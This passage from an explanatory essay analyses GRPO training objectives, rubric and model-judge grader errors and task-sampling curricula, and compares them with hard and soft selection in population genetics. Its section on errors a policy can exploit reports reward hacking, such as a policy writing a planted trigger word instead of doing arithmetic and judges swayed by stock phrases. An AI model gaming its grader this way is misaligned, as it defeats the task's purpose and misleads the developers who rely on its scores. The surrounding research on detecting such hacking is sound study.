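They then trained policies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so by the end most of the apparent new learning was probably the judge's error. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. When the weaker judge was used for training, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, they were still rising at the end.

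About a third of the errors involved responses that covered only one part of a two-part criterion. In others, the judge credited the response with a claim it never made, or accepted something that was on topic but didn't meet the criterion. The stronger judge made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

A better judge cannot make up for important omissions in a rubric, however. After a policy was trained with the stronger judge, models scoring with the rubric still preferred it to the original, but models scoring without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that criteria which reward the presence of particular content encourage long answers full of claims, although their evidence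 is correlational.

Researchers have tried changing the rubric during training so that the policy cannot learn its quirks. *The Training Grounds* describes DR Tulu, a research agent whose rubrics evolve along with the policy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the grader randomly omits some criteria at every step. Dropping the second criterion from the bicarbonate rubric and dividing by the remaining weights raises the 0.7 response to 1.0, while dropping the first lowers it to 0.4. To detect hacking, the researchers regularly compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge on unfamiliar prompts. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. When the rubric changes, an identical response can earn different rewards at different steps, which is another way real training departs from maximising a fixed J.

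### Model judges

A model judge can also work without a checklist, by rating a response or comparing two. NVIDIA's chat judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* takes a conversation, two candidate responses, and any principles the developers want applied. It predicts a score for each response and a score for their ranking. If there are several principles, it does this for each one and then predicts overall scores, and only the overall scores become the reward. Developers can therefore change what the training rewards by changing the principles, without retraining the judge.

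NVIDIA built this judge from Ultra itself because large policies had increasingly learned to exploit smaller judges. Judges that reason before scoring were harder to exploit, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA doesn't report how often the new judge is wrong, so it is hard to tell how much the larger model helped.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tested a model judge on the same 500 maths problems as the rule-based checker. The judge passed 168 wrong answers and failed 81 correct ones. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The model being graded copied the sum incorrectly and produced a string of empty answer boxes, and the judge accepted it. Other judges more often err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for maths that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2%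 of correct ones.

Judges can also respond to text with no bearing on quality. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a few stock symbols and opening phrases raised the average rate of wrong passes to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. These models are older, so the figures may not apply to current judges. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Another study estimated that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

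A comparison does not establish that either response is good, because the better of two false answers still wins. Judges may also do worse as the policies they score become more capable. One judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong responses to rejecting 17% as stronger models produced the responses. That measurement was outside reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy at the start of training may be a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

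### Errors that a policy can learn to use

Whether the policy can cause a grader's errors matters more than how often they occur, so a policy can still train well under a grader with a high error rate and be ruined by one with a low error rate.

Suppose the errors are random. A grader that passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong attempts and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones gives right attempts an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and wrong attempts an average of ρ⁺. The difference is

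$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With ρ⁺ at 5% and ρ⁻ at 15%, right attempts still earn 0.8 more than wrong ones on average, so the policy learns in the right direction but more slowly. One experiment flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a difference of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, so the average difference in reward doesn't fully determine whether a model learns.

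Errors tied to a feature of the response are more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted a fault in an arithmetic checker so that it passed any response containing a particular word. The policy learned to write the word instead of doing the arithmetic, and its true pass rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. The policy did not exploit a planted fault that worked only half the time. GRPO has no way to avoid reward hacking, since it strengthens whatever scores above average.

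A policy can only exploit a fault that it finds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted eight known biases in a rubric judge to see when hacking would begin. Six of the biases led to hacking, after 68 to 478 steps, and the other two never did. Faulty tests can be fairly harmless for the same reason. In one study, training on leaky programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed performance on new problems by only 0.2.

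*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect when a verifier passes incorrect responses, because a rising reward may come from either skill or hacking. The paper proposes checking some responses against a separate source of truth and using the results to correct the training update. Comparing grades with those of a stronger judge serves a similar purpose, as long as the same tricks don't fool that judge.

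In the ecological view, a fault in the grader is part of the niche. Policies have learned to answer in Chinese when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, which is a good adaptation to that checker and useless almost anywhere else. The single-objective view explains the same behaviour as successful maximisation of a badly written reward. Both views explain reward hacking, so it does not by itself help to choose between them.

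### How much "verifiable" covers

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Exact checks and model-graded rubrics use the same formula but differ mainly in how the grader decides whether a criterion is met. Anyone can rerun a comparison of two numbers and see why it passed, but a judgment about whether a response "explains the risks clearly" depends on which model makes it and how the prompt is worded.

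Even the strictest checks depend on human choices. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, can verify that a proof supports a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. Test suites depend on someone's choice of inputs, and state checks depend on someone's idea of the right result. The least strict grader, a chat judge, takes its standard from its own training and a few principles. NVIDIA combined maths, software engineering and chat in a single stage that it called RLVR, so in practice "verifiable" now means little more than "a machine can produce the score". Developers also mix graders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

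The graders' scores have no common unit. A 1 from an answer checker means that the final answer matched, while a 1 from a test suite means that no required test failed. A 0.7 from a rubric might describe a safe prescription with the calculation missing, and a chat judge's score might only mean that one response was better than another. All of these scores can rank attempts at the same prompt, which is all GRPO needs. Averaging them over the whole mixture would require a common unit, because the average counts a point for a correct proof answer and a point from a chat judge as equal.

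## Do many rewards still add up to one objective?

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek and NVIDIA used, compares attempts only with others at the same prompt, so it never averages scores across environments. At least for graders that only pass or fail an attempt, we can use calculus to check whether GRPO's summed updates amount to gradient ascent on a single function.

With such graders, the expected reward in an environment is its pass rate, so the average reward J becomes

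$$J = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

where w_i is environment i's share of the prompts and p_i is its pass rate. This is the mean pass rate over the mixture. Tasks within an environment usually differ in difficulty, so strictly the sum should run over tasks, but using one pass rate per environment keeps the arithmetic short.

### What the division does

In the date-bug example, where four of sixteen attempts pass, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These numbers, called *advantages*, determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt.

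Now suppose the grader awards 10 points for a pass, as the one in Tülu 3 did. The mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. A developer therefore can't give an environment more influence by scaling up its rewards, and has to give it more prompts instead. This normalization partly solves the problem that graders have no common unit, since a rubric scored out of 100 has no more influence than an answer checker that returns 0 or 1.

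The division also discards how large the gaps between rewards were, which a developer might want to keep. If a judge gives two essays 0.70 and 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts the division keeps only the sign of the difference. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps, but not their absolute sizes. So if sixteen essays are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by chance, GRPO gives that noise as much weight as real differences in quality.

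Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA used the division for the reasoning models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), applying it to both pass/fail results and scores from a learned reward model.

### The function that GRPO climbs

Let r be the score of an attempt, 1 or 0, and p the pass rate on its prompt. In a very large group the mean score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantage is

$$A = \frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

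Each attempt has a direction in which changing the weights would make that attempt more likely. If one multiplies each attempt's direction by its score and averages over many attempts, the result is ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate, which points the way the pass rate rises fastest. Subtracting the mean from the scores does not change this average. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales it, so GRPO's average update for the prompt is

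$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Call the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) the environment's *pull*, the weight that training gives to each unit of improvement in its pass rate. The pull is also the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function. GRPO therefore climbs

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i}$$

and not the mean pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, published this derivation, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) contains another proof.

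The pull is smallest at a pass rate of 50% and grows towards 0% and 100%. It is the same at 95% as at 5%. In practice groups are not very large, so the third column below uses an exact formula. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for groups of any size.

| Pass rate | Pull, very large groups | Pull, groups of 16 | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
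| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.7 | 15% |

The third column already accounts for groups in which every attempt gets the same score, since the policy learns nothing from them. With sixteen attempts per group, the pull cannot exceed √15, about 3.9, however rare success is. The pull of 10 therefore requires far larger groups than developers normally use.

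Davis and Recht show that for any fixed group size, even a small one, GRPO's average update is the gradient of a single increasing function of the pass rate. With groups of sixteen, that function is less steep than the arcsine when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

An update that improves one environment at the expense of another can raise the mean pass rate but lower the arcsine sum. Take the earlier mixture of 60% maths and 40% debugging, with pass rates of 50% and 20%. If an update raises maths to 60% and lowers debugging to 9%, the mean pass rate rises from 0.38 to 0.396, but the arcsine sum falls from 1.313 to 1.307. GRPO protects a weak environment more than the mean does. With maths at 60%, the arcsine sum is lower than before if debugging falls below about 9.5%, whereas the mean pass rate is lower only if debugging falls below 5%.

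### How hard tasks get more weight

A very hard task can have a large pull and still produce a small update, because its pass rate changes slowly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with pass/fail graders, the update from a group of attempts exactly equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction of its successes and the average direction of its failures. The standard deviation is 0.5 when eight of sixteen attempts pass and 0.24 when only one does. If successes and failures differ by the same amount in both groups, the evenly split group moves the weights about twice as far. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the square of the standard deviation, and the evenly split group would move them more than four times as far.

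Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on 215,608 maths problems, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on each one over 64 attempts. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division, up from 13.9% without it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, an ordinary size, the increase was modest, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

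Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are a bigger concern, because the model learns nothing from them. On the same problems, this would happen in about 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen. Larger groups help with most of these cases, but not with the 11.2% of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved every time or never.

These results also explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees prefer a pass rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has mixed results 28% of the time, and a group of 64 does 73% of the time.

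Bay and Yearick's derivation leaves out clipping (a limit on how far one update can change an attempt's probability), the penalty for straying from the starting model, and attempts written by an older version of the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* comes fairly close to this idealised case, since NVIDIA removed the penalty and made a single update from each batch of fresh attempts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is further from it, because its asynchronous training can use attempts from a slightly older policy. So even where every grader returns a pass or a fail, the arcsine sum only approximates the objective that a large run optimises.

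### Leaving the division out

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. On average, its updates follow the gradient of the mean pass rate, so every unit of improvement counts equally whether the task is hard or easy. The scale of the rewards then matters again, because an environment that awards 10 points for a pass has ten times the influence of one that awards 1 point, and developers have to choose the scales deliberately. Leaving out the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages become nearly three times smaller when one attempt in eight succeeds, and roughly ten times smaller with a single success in a group of 64 to 128.

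Another variant, GDPO, is for tasks where each attempt earns several rewards, such as DeepSeek's separate rewards for accuracy and format. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so rare successes count for more than common ones. Suppose that in a group of sixteen attempts, one is correct but badly formatted, eight are well formatted but wrong, and seven are neither correct nor well formatted. With 1 point for each quality, the correct attempt and the well-formatted ones have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct attempt about 2.9 (3.9 for accuracy and −1 for format) and each well-formatted wrong answer about 0.7 (−0.26 for accuracy and +1 for format).

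Other algorithms correspond to other functions. Davis and Recht show that keeping only the correct attempts and training the model to imitate them is close to gradient ascent on the logarithm of the pass rate p. The pull is then about 1/p, or 100 at a pass rate of 1%, provided there are enough attempts to find the successes.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. Each function rises whenever the pass rate rises, so a policy flexible enough to solve every task would reach the same optimum under all of them. Training can get there faster under some functions than others. Bay and Yearick's simulation started 6,000 tasks at realistic difficulties and trained each for 150 steps in groups of eight. GRPO brought the hardest quarter to an average pass rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated task had its own parameter,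 so improving one could never harm another. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so the choice of function can also change where training ends up.

### One policy in two environments

Suppose that in environment A, thorough answers pass 90% of the time and brief ones 10%. In environment B, thorough answers pass 10% of the time and brief ones 70%. Each environment supplies half of the prompts.

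A policy that cannot tell which environment a prompt comes from has to use the same mix of answers in both. If it gives thorough answers with probability q, its pass rates are

$$p_A = 0.1 + 0.8q, \qquad p_B = 0.7 - 0.6q$$

The mean is 0.4 + 0.1q, which is highest when q = 1. GRPO changes how strongly each environment pulls on the policy, but at every value of q the gain in A outweighs the loss in B. Under both rules, the policy ends up always giving thorough answers, with pass rates of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B and a mean of 0.5.

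A policy that can tell the environments apart gives thorough answers in A and brief ones in B. Its pass rates are 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, with a mean of 0.8, again under both rules.

The two policies come from the same training on the same objective, but one has a single habit and fails in B nine times out of ten, while the other has a separate adaptation for each environment. They differ because only the second can tell the environments apart, a factor the formula for the objective doesn't include. A list of tools or a code repository in the prompt usually makes the environment obvious. It could be less obvious when two suppliers' office tasks look alike but have different rubrics.

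The rules can also lead to different policies. Suppose thorough answers pass only 1% of the time in B, and the policy still can't tell the environments apart. The mean pass rate is still highest, at 0.455, when every answer is thorough. But GRPO's pull in B grows so large as the pass rate there approaches 1% that training settles at about 72% thorough answers with very large groups and about 74% with groups of sixteen. With very large groups, the mean pass rate is then 0.44, slightly below the maximum, with 0.67 in A and 0.21 in B.

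### Choosing which tasks to practise

The shares have been fixed so far, but developers often change them during a run, mainly to avoid wasting attempts on groups with identical scores. Okonkwo and colleagues estimate that these groups make up about half of a batch when the sampler picks tasks uniformly at random. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces them with new groups until every group in the batch has mixed scores. This takes more attempts but does not change the function, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update.

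Other rules favour tasks of a particular difficulty. *expo* (2026) keeps a running estimate of the pass rate on every question and samples questions near 50% most often, with the probability falling in a bell curve on either side. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that any such rule still defines a single function, as long as a task's chance of selection depends only on its own current pass rate. Multiplying the pull by the chance of selection, and integrating the product from a pass rate of zero to the current one, gives the function.

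They also show that choosing tasks by a bell curve around a target pass rate approximately maximises a smoothed count of the tasks whose pass rate exceeds the target. So a developer who concentrates on tasks near 50% trains the policy to get as many tasks as possible past 50%, with little effect on tasks that already pass 90% of the time. Their sampler starts with a target of 50% and moves it towards harder tasks as long as enough groups of attempts contain both passes and failures. The target settled at about 29% with groups of eight and 18% with groups of sixteen. The sampler raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 2.8 to 2.9 points over ordinary GRPO. It also beat discarding and replacing groups without mixed results by about one point, with roughly half the attempts. They tested it only on maths, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

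The theorem assumes that practising one task has no effect on the others. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mix in which the policy passes some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never, because the ones it never passes become learnable after some training on the others.

Dropping a task when its pass rate reaches about 70% is a simple selection rule, and its effect depends on whether the task can come back. If it returns whenever its pass rate falls below 70%, the chance of selection depends only on the current pass rate, and Dr. GRPO then climbs

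$$\sum_i w_i \min(p_i,\, 0.7)$$

With GRPO's division, the function is the arcsine sum, with each task's contribution capped at its value for a 70% pass rate. The remaining tasks fill the empty places in the batch. This increases all their shares by the same factor, so the step gets larger but its direction doesn't change.

No such formula exists if a dropped task never comes back, and the two environments show why. The table gives the outcome for the policy that can't tell the environments apart, when half its answers are thorough at the start.

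| Rule | Thorough answers at the end | Pass rate in A | Pass rate in B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares throughout | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always practise the environment with the lower pass rate | 43% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Drop at 0.7, return when below 0.7 | 75% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Drop at 0.7 for good, both from the start | 0% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Drop at 0.7 for good, B first and A afterwards | 75% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

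When training starts with both environments, the policy becomes more thorough until it passes 70% of the time in A, and the developer retires A. Only B remains, so the policy becomes brief, its pass rate in A falls to 10%, and nothing in the training corrects this. When training starts with B alone, the policy becomes brief, the developer retires B at about 70%, and training on A then makes the policy thorough. The final policy depends on which environment remains last, even though the tasks, threshold and algorithm are the same. By contrast, training on whichever environment has the lower pass rate optimizes one fixed function, the lower of the two pass rates.

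A task can also leave the training mixture too early by chance. If the developer estimates pass rates from sixteen attempts, a task that the policy passes 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of scoring 12 or more and being removed. If removal is permanent, one lucky group of attempts can end training on a half-learned task.

A policy that could tell the environments apart would avoid most of this problem. It would reach 70% in A and in B separately, and removing one would not affect the other. So permanently removing an environment does serious damage only if tasks compete within the same weights, which researchers can measure.

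### Objectives that change on a timetable

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA measured the pass rate on every task with the model that was about to begin reinforcement learning, and removed the tasks it passed every time. Each batch then contained a fixed proportion of samples from each domain. Within a domain, the sampler chose tasks using a bell curve over pass rates, and the centre of the curve fell linearly during training, so the tasks became harder. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reused this method. Because the proportions are fixed, a domain doesn't gain influence when the model does well on it. This resembles what biologists call soft selection, in which each niche supplies a set share of the next generation.

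Such a run optimises a different function at each step, and the timetable sets their order. The last function, dominated by hard tasks, has the most influence on the finished model, and easy tasks that the model forgets late in the run get little further practice. NVIDIA reports that the curriculum gave stable learning across several domains, whereas random sampling with the same proportions favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones effectively.

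The schedule can be adjusted during training instead of being fixed in advance. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) compares a fixed schedule with one adjusted by feedback from the run. It uses Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by combining two to five given numbers. Both schedules use a bell curve that moves from puzzles with two numbers towards puzzles with five. With feedback, two runs that start from the same model can maximize different sequences of objective functions because of chance differences early in training.

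Zarov and colleagues went further by sampling their 147 environments by absolute learning progress, so the policy practiced more where its scores had recently risen or fallen. This is a sensible use of compute, since an environment where scores do not change is probably either mastered or too hard. But two policies with identical pass rates in every environment would get different mixtures if one had been improving and the other had not changed, so the sampling rule cannot be written as a function of current pass rates.

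### When there is no function at all

Partial credit causes a problem even when the shares never change. With a pass/fail grader, the pass rate determines the spread of scores, and the arcsine result depends on this. With a rubric, the spread can vary independently of the average. Suppose the policy averages 0.5 on two tasks, but its scores are 0.4 or 0.6 on one and 0 or 1 on the other. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives a point of average score a weight of 10 on the first task and 2 on the second. If the policy becomes more consistent on a task without raising its average score, that task's weight rises.

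On any single prompt, the update still points towards a higher average score. Across prompts, how the update trades one task off against another now depends on how spread out the scores are as well as how high they are. In general, such updates are not the gradient of any function of the weights. NVIDIA's mixtures include chat, so the arcsine sum can describe only the part that uses pass/fail graders.

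Rewards that depend on several attempts at once can still have a clear objective. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) score a set of answers by multiplying its average reward by a measure of how varied its reasoning strategies are, so a wrong answer that uses a new strategy can receive a positive advantage. No fixed reward for individual answers would reproduce this, but the expected score of a set is still one function, and they derive updates that increase it.

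Suppose ordinary GRPO uses a judge that compares two answers to the same prompt and gives 1 to the better and 0 to the worse. The average reward is then 0.5 for every policy, so J is flat. GRPO still changes the weights, because it makes each winning answer more likely. If the judge ranks answers by a consistent notion of quality, the policy improves by that standard while its average reward stays at 0.5. If the judge prefers friendly answers to concise ones, concise answers to detailed ones, and detailed answers to friendly ones, the policy can cycle among these styles, even though each step improves on the current policy's answers.

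## How does natural selection act on a population spread over many niches?

GRPO compares attempts only within a prompt, yet its updates optimize a single function when the graders are pass/fail. In the 1950s, population geneticists studied a similar arrangement, in which larvae compete only with their neighbours on the same plant. They asked whether this local competition preserves several types of insect or leaves one type everywhere. The answer depends on how many adults each plant contributes to the next generation.

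A *niche* in these models is a place with its own survival rates. A *specialist* does very well in one niche and badly elsewhere, while a *generalist* does moderately well in many. *Plasticity* means that one genotype (an individual's set of gene variants) produces different traits in different conditions, as when a plant grows broader leaves in shade than in sun.

### Two gene variants on two plants

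CSHL Press' *Balancing Selection in a Heterogeneous Environment*, a supplement to an evolution textbook, describes an insect that lays half its eggs on plant A and half on plant B. Suppose one of the insect's genes has two variants, with the same success rates as the thorough and brief answers in the earlier two-environment example. Larvae with one variant survive 90% of the time on plant A and 10% on plant B. Larvae with the other survive 10% of the time on A and 70% on B. Call them A-specialists and B-specialists. If each plant receives 1,000 eggs, half of each type, the survivors are:

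| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| A-specialists | 450 | 50 |
| B-specialists | 50 | 350 |

In the model of Dempster (1955), every survivor joins the breeding population, so plant A contributes 500 adults and plant B 400. This is *hard selection*, in which a niche contributes more adults when more of its insects survive. A-specialists make up 500 of the 900 adults, or 56%. Averaged over both plants, an A-specialist survives 50% of the time and a B-specialist 40%, so the ratio of A-specialists to B-specialists grows by a quarter every generation. After ten generations it is about 9 to 1, and the B-specialists eventually disappear. Whatever the survival rates, the type with the higher average eventually replaces the other, even if the other survives better on one of the plants.

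In Howard Levene's 1953 model, each plant has room for a fixed number of adults, say 200. This is *soft selection*, in which each niche contributes a fixed share of the next generation's parents. A-specialists take 180 of the 200 places on plant A and 25 of the 200 on plant B, so they make up 51% of the adults.

The fixed number of places protects rare types. When A-specialists are very rare, nearly every larva on plant A is a B-specialist with a 10% chance of surviving, so an A-specialist there is nine times as likely as its neighbours to get a place. Even with their poor survival on plant B, A-specialists' share of the population grows about 4.6-fold in a generation. When B-specialists are rare, their share grows about 3.6-fold, so neither type can die out.

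Kisdi (2001) writes Levene's rule for two habitats of any size. If q is the fraction of A-specialists and the plants are equal, the fraction in the next generation is

$$q' = q\left[\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.1+0.8q} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.7-0.6q}\right]$$

The denominators are the average survival rates on the two plants. The bracket equals 1 when q is about 0.52, and the population settles there.

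*Polymorphism in a varied environment* (Maynard Smith and Hoekstra, 1980) derives both models from one curve, which relates the number of adults a plant produces to the number of eggs laid on it. When there are few eggs, the number of adults is proportional to the number of eggs, which gives Dempster's model. When there are many, the number of adults levels off at what the plant can support, which gives Levene's model if that limit is the same for every type. If the plant supports more adults of the type that survives better, one type takes over even on a crowded plant. Real populations fall between these extremes.

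### One function for two niches

Soft selection also climbs a function. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, sets out a theorem about Levene's model. If niche i supplies a share c_i of the adults and the average survival rate there is w̄_i, selection never lowers

$$\prod_i \bar{w}_i^{\,c_i}$$

Soft selection tends to increase the geometric mean of the niches' average survival rates. With two equal niches, this is the square root of the product of the two averages. Hard selection tends to increase the arithmetic mean instead.

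| A-specialists | Average survival on A | Average survival on B | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 52% | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The theorem rules out endless cycles, and genes as simple as this one have only one stable outcome. The theorem assumes that adults from all niches mix completely in every generation, and that a type's chance of surviving in a niche doesn't depend on which other types live there.

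So a population can come to consist of local specialists while selection increases the value of a single function. The two descriptions of training are compatible in the same way.

The logarithm of the geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the survival rates. Davis and Recht found the same function for training that keeps only the correct attempts and imitates them. The match is exact in a simple case, where a policy that cannot tell environments A and B apart starts with half its answers thorough and then copies the mix of answers among its successes. If the developer pools all the successes, the share of thorough answers rises to 56%, as under hard selection. If the developer takes equal numbers of successes from each environment, the share rises to 51%, as under soft selection. GRPO matches neither kind of selection. In this example it ends with only thorough answers, as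 hard selection does, but it gives a weak environment more weight than hard selection would.

This also limits the resemblance between soft selection and NVIDIA's fixed proportions of prompts in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Prompts are like eggs, and both Levene and Dempster give each plant a fixed share of the eggs. Selection is soft only if each plant's influence on the next generation is fixed too. In training, whether each environment's influence is fixed depends on how the algorithm weights successes.

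### How easily variety disappears

In the example, the two types' survival rates differ so much that Levene's model keeps both as long as plant A supplies between about 10% and 87% of the adults. For a gene with a 10% advantage in one niche and a 10% disadvantage in the other, Maynard Smith and Hoekstra calculated that both types persist only if the niche where the gene helps supplies 50–55% of the adults. With a 1% advantage, the range shrinks to 50–50.5%. They concluded that differences between niches can preserve variety on their own only when the selective advantages are large.

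Different types coexist much more easily if each seeks out the niche that suits it. In an example from CSHL Press, 75% of each type starts life on its own plant. Both types can then persist even with identical survival rates, because the rarer type has less competition on its plant.

Generalists can also drive out specialists. Bürger describes two equal niches and two perfect specialists, each of which survives only in its own niche, where its relative success is 1. A generalist whose relative success is below 0.5 in both niches cannot invade, and the specialists divide the population equally. At 0.5 or above, the generalist replaces both specialists. In models of this kind, except in special cases, no more variants can persist than there are niches, and some niches may have no variant of their own.

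Vale (2013), in *Killing them softly*, wrote that nobody had clearly demonstrated the theory's most consistent prediction, that hard selection preserves less genetic variation than soft selection. In one of the few attempts to test it, Graham Bell kept a mixture of strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas* in varied conditions for 50 generations, and substantial genetic variation remained under both kinds of selection. Vale suggests that the experiment may have been too short to show a difference, or that a mixture of nutrients may not have worked like separate patches.

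### Fine and coarse grain

Levins (1968), in *Evolution in Changing Environments*, connected how organisms cope with short-term changes to how populations divide up their surroundings. His theory distinguishes environments by their grain. In a *coarse-grained* environment, an individual spends its whole life in one niche, like a larva on its plant. In a *fine-grained* one, it moves through many niches during its life, like a bird that eats seeds in the morning and insects in the afternoon. The bird's total intake is what matters, so it can make up for a bad morning later, but a larva on the wrong plant can't make up for it in another niche.

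Variation over time has a different effect, because success multiplies across generations instead of adding up as it does within one lifetime, so a single very bad generation can greatly reduce a lineage. A generalist that survives 35% of the time on either plant loses under both soft and hard selection when plants A and B grow every year. But if only plant A grows in one year and only plant B in the next, the generalist's survival over two years is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. The A-specialist's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the B-specialist's is 0.07, so the generalist takes over.

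| Conditions | Types left in the long run |
|---|---|
| Both plants every year, hard selection | A-specialists |
| Both plants every year, soft selection | A-specialists (52%) and B-specialists (48%) |
| Plants alternate from year to year | Generalists |

Biologists often say that natural selection maximises geometric mean fitness, but *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) warns that the slogan "misleads as often as it helps". In the insect example, the relevant geometric mean differs between the two cases. When the plants alternate, the type with the highest geometric mean of its own survival rates wins. Under soft selection, however, selection raises a geometric mean of the niches' average survival rates, which is highest for a mixture of types.

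Training is coarse-grained if each rollout counts as an individual, because a rollout takes place in only one environment. It is fine-grained if the policy counts as the individual, because the policy attempts tasks from many environments in every batch, and a gain in maths can make up for a loss on debugging. The average J describes the fine-grained case.

### What microbes do

Microbes reproduce quickly, so biologists can watch specialists and generalists evolve in the laboratory. Rees Kassen reviewed such experiments in 2002. Usually, variable conditions produce generalists and constant conditions produce specialists (*Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards*). Researchers have found this pattern in viruses, bacteria, algae and insects.

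One experiment of this type used *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of a squid. *Adaptation to pH stress by Vibrio fischeri can affect its symbiosis* describes lines that evolved for 2,000 generations in acid (pH 6), in alkali (pH 10), or in a regime that included both. All of them outcompeted their ancestors in the conditions where they had evolved. Over the same number of generations, the acid specialists improved by 80–90% in acid, while the alkaline specialists improved by about 60% in alkali.

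Biologists usually assume that specialists reflect a *trade-off*, meaning that a trait which helps in one niche harms the organism in another. But *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes in yeast* notes that experiments have often failed to detect such harm. A mutation may help in one niche and have no effect elsewhere, which can look like a trade-off. Specialists may also be common just because they evolve faster than generalists. Some populations have adapted in constant conditions but not in variable ones. Similarly, a model that is strong in maths and weak in debugging may not show a trade-off, since the maths training may have had no effect on its debugging.

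Varied environments don't always produce specialists. Hesse, Best and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial heterogeneity lowers rather than increases host–parasite specialization*, let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a virus that kills it. Each population lived in two connected halves, with either the same or different nutrients. The bacteria and viruses became less specialised to each other when the nutrients differed, the opposite of what was expected. Hesse and colleagues argue that diverse conditions select most strongly for generalists, even when being a generalist has disadvantages.

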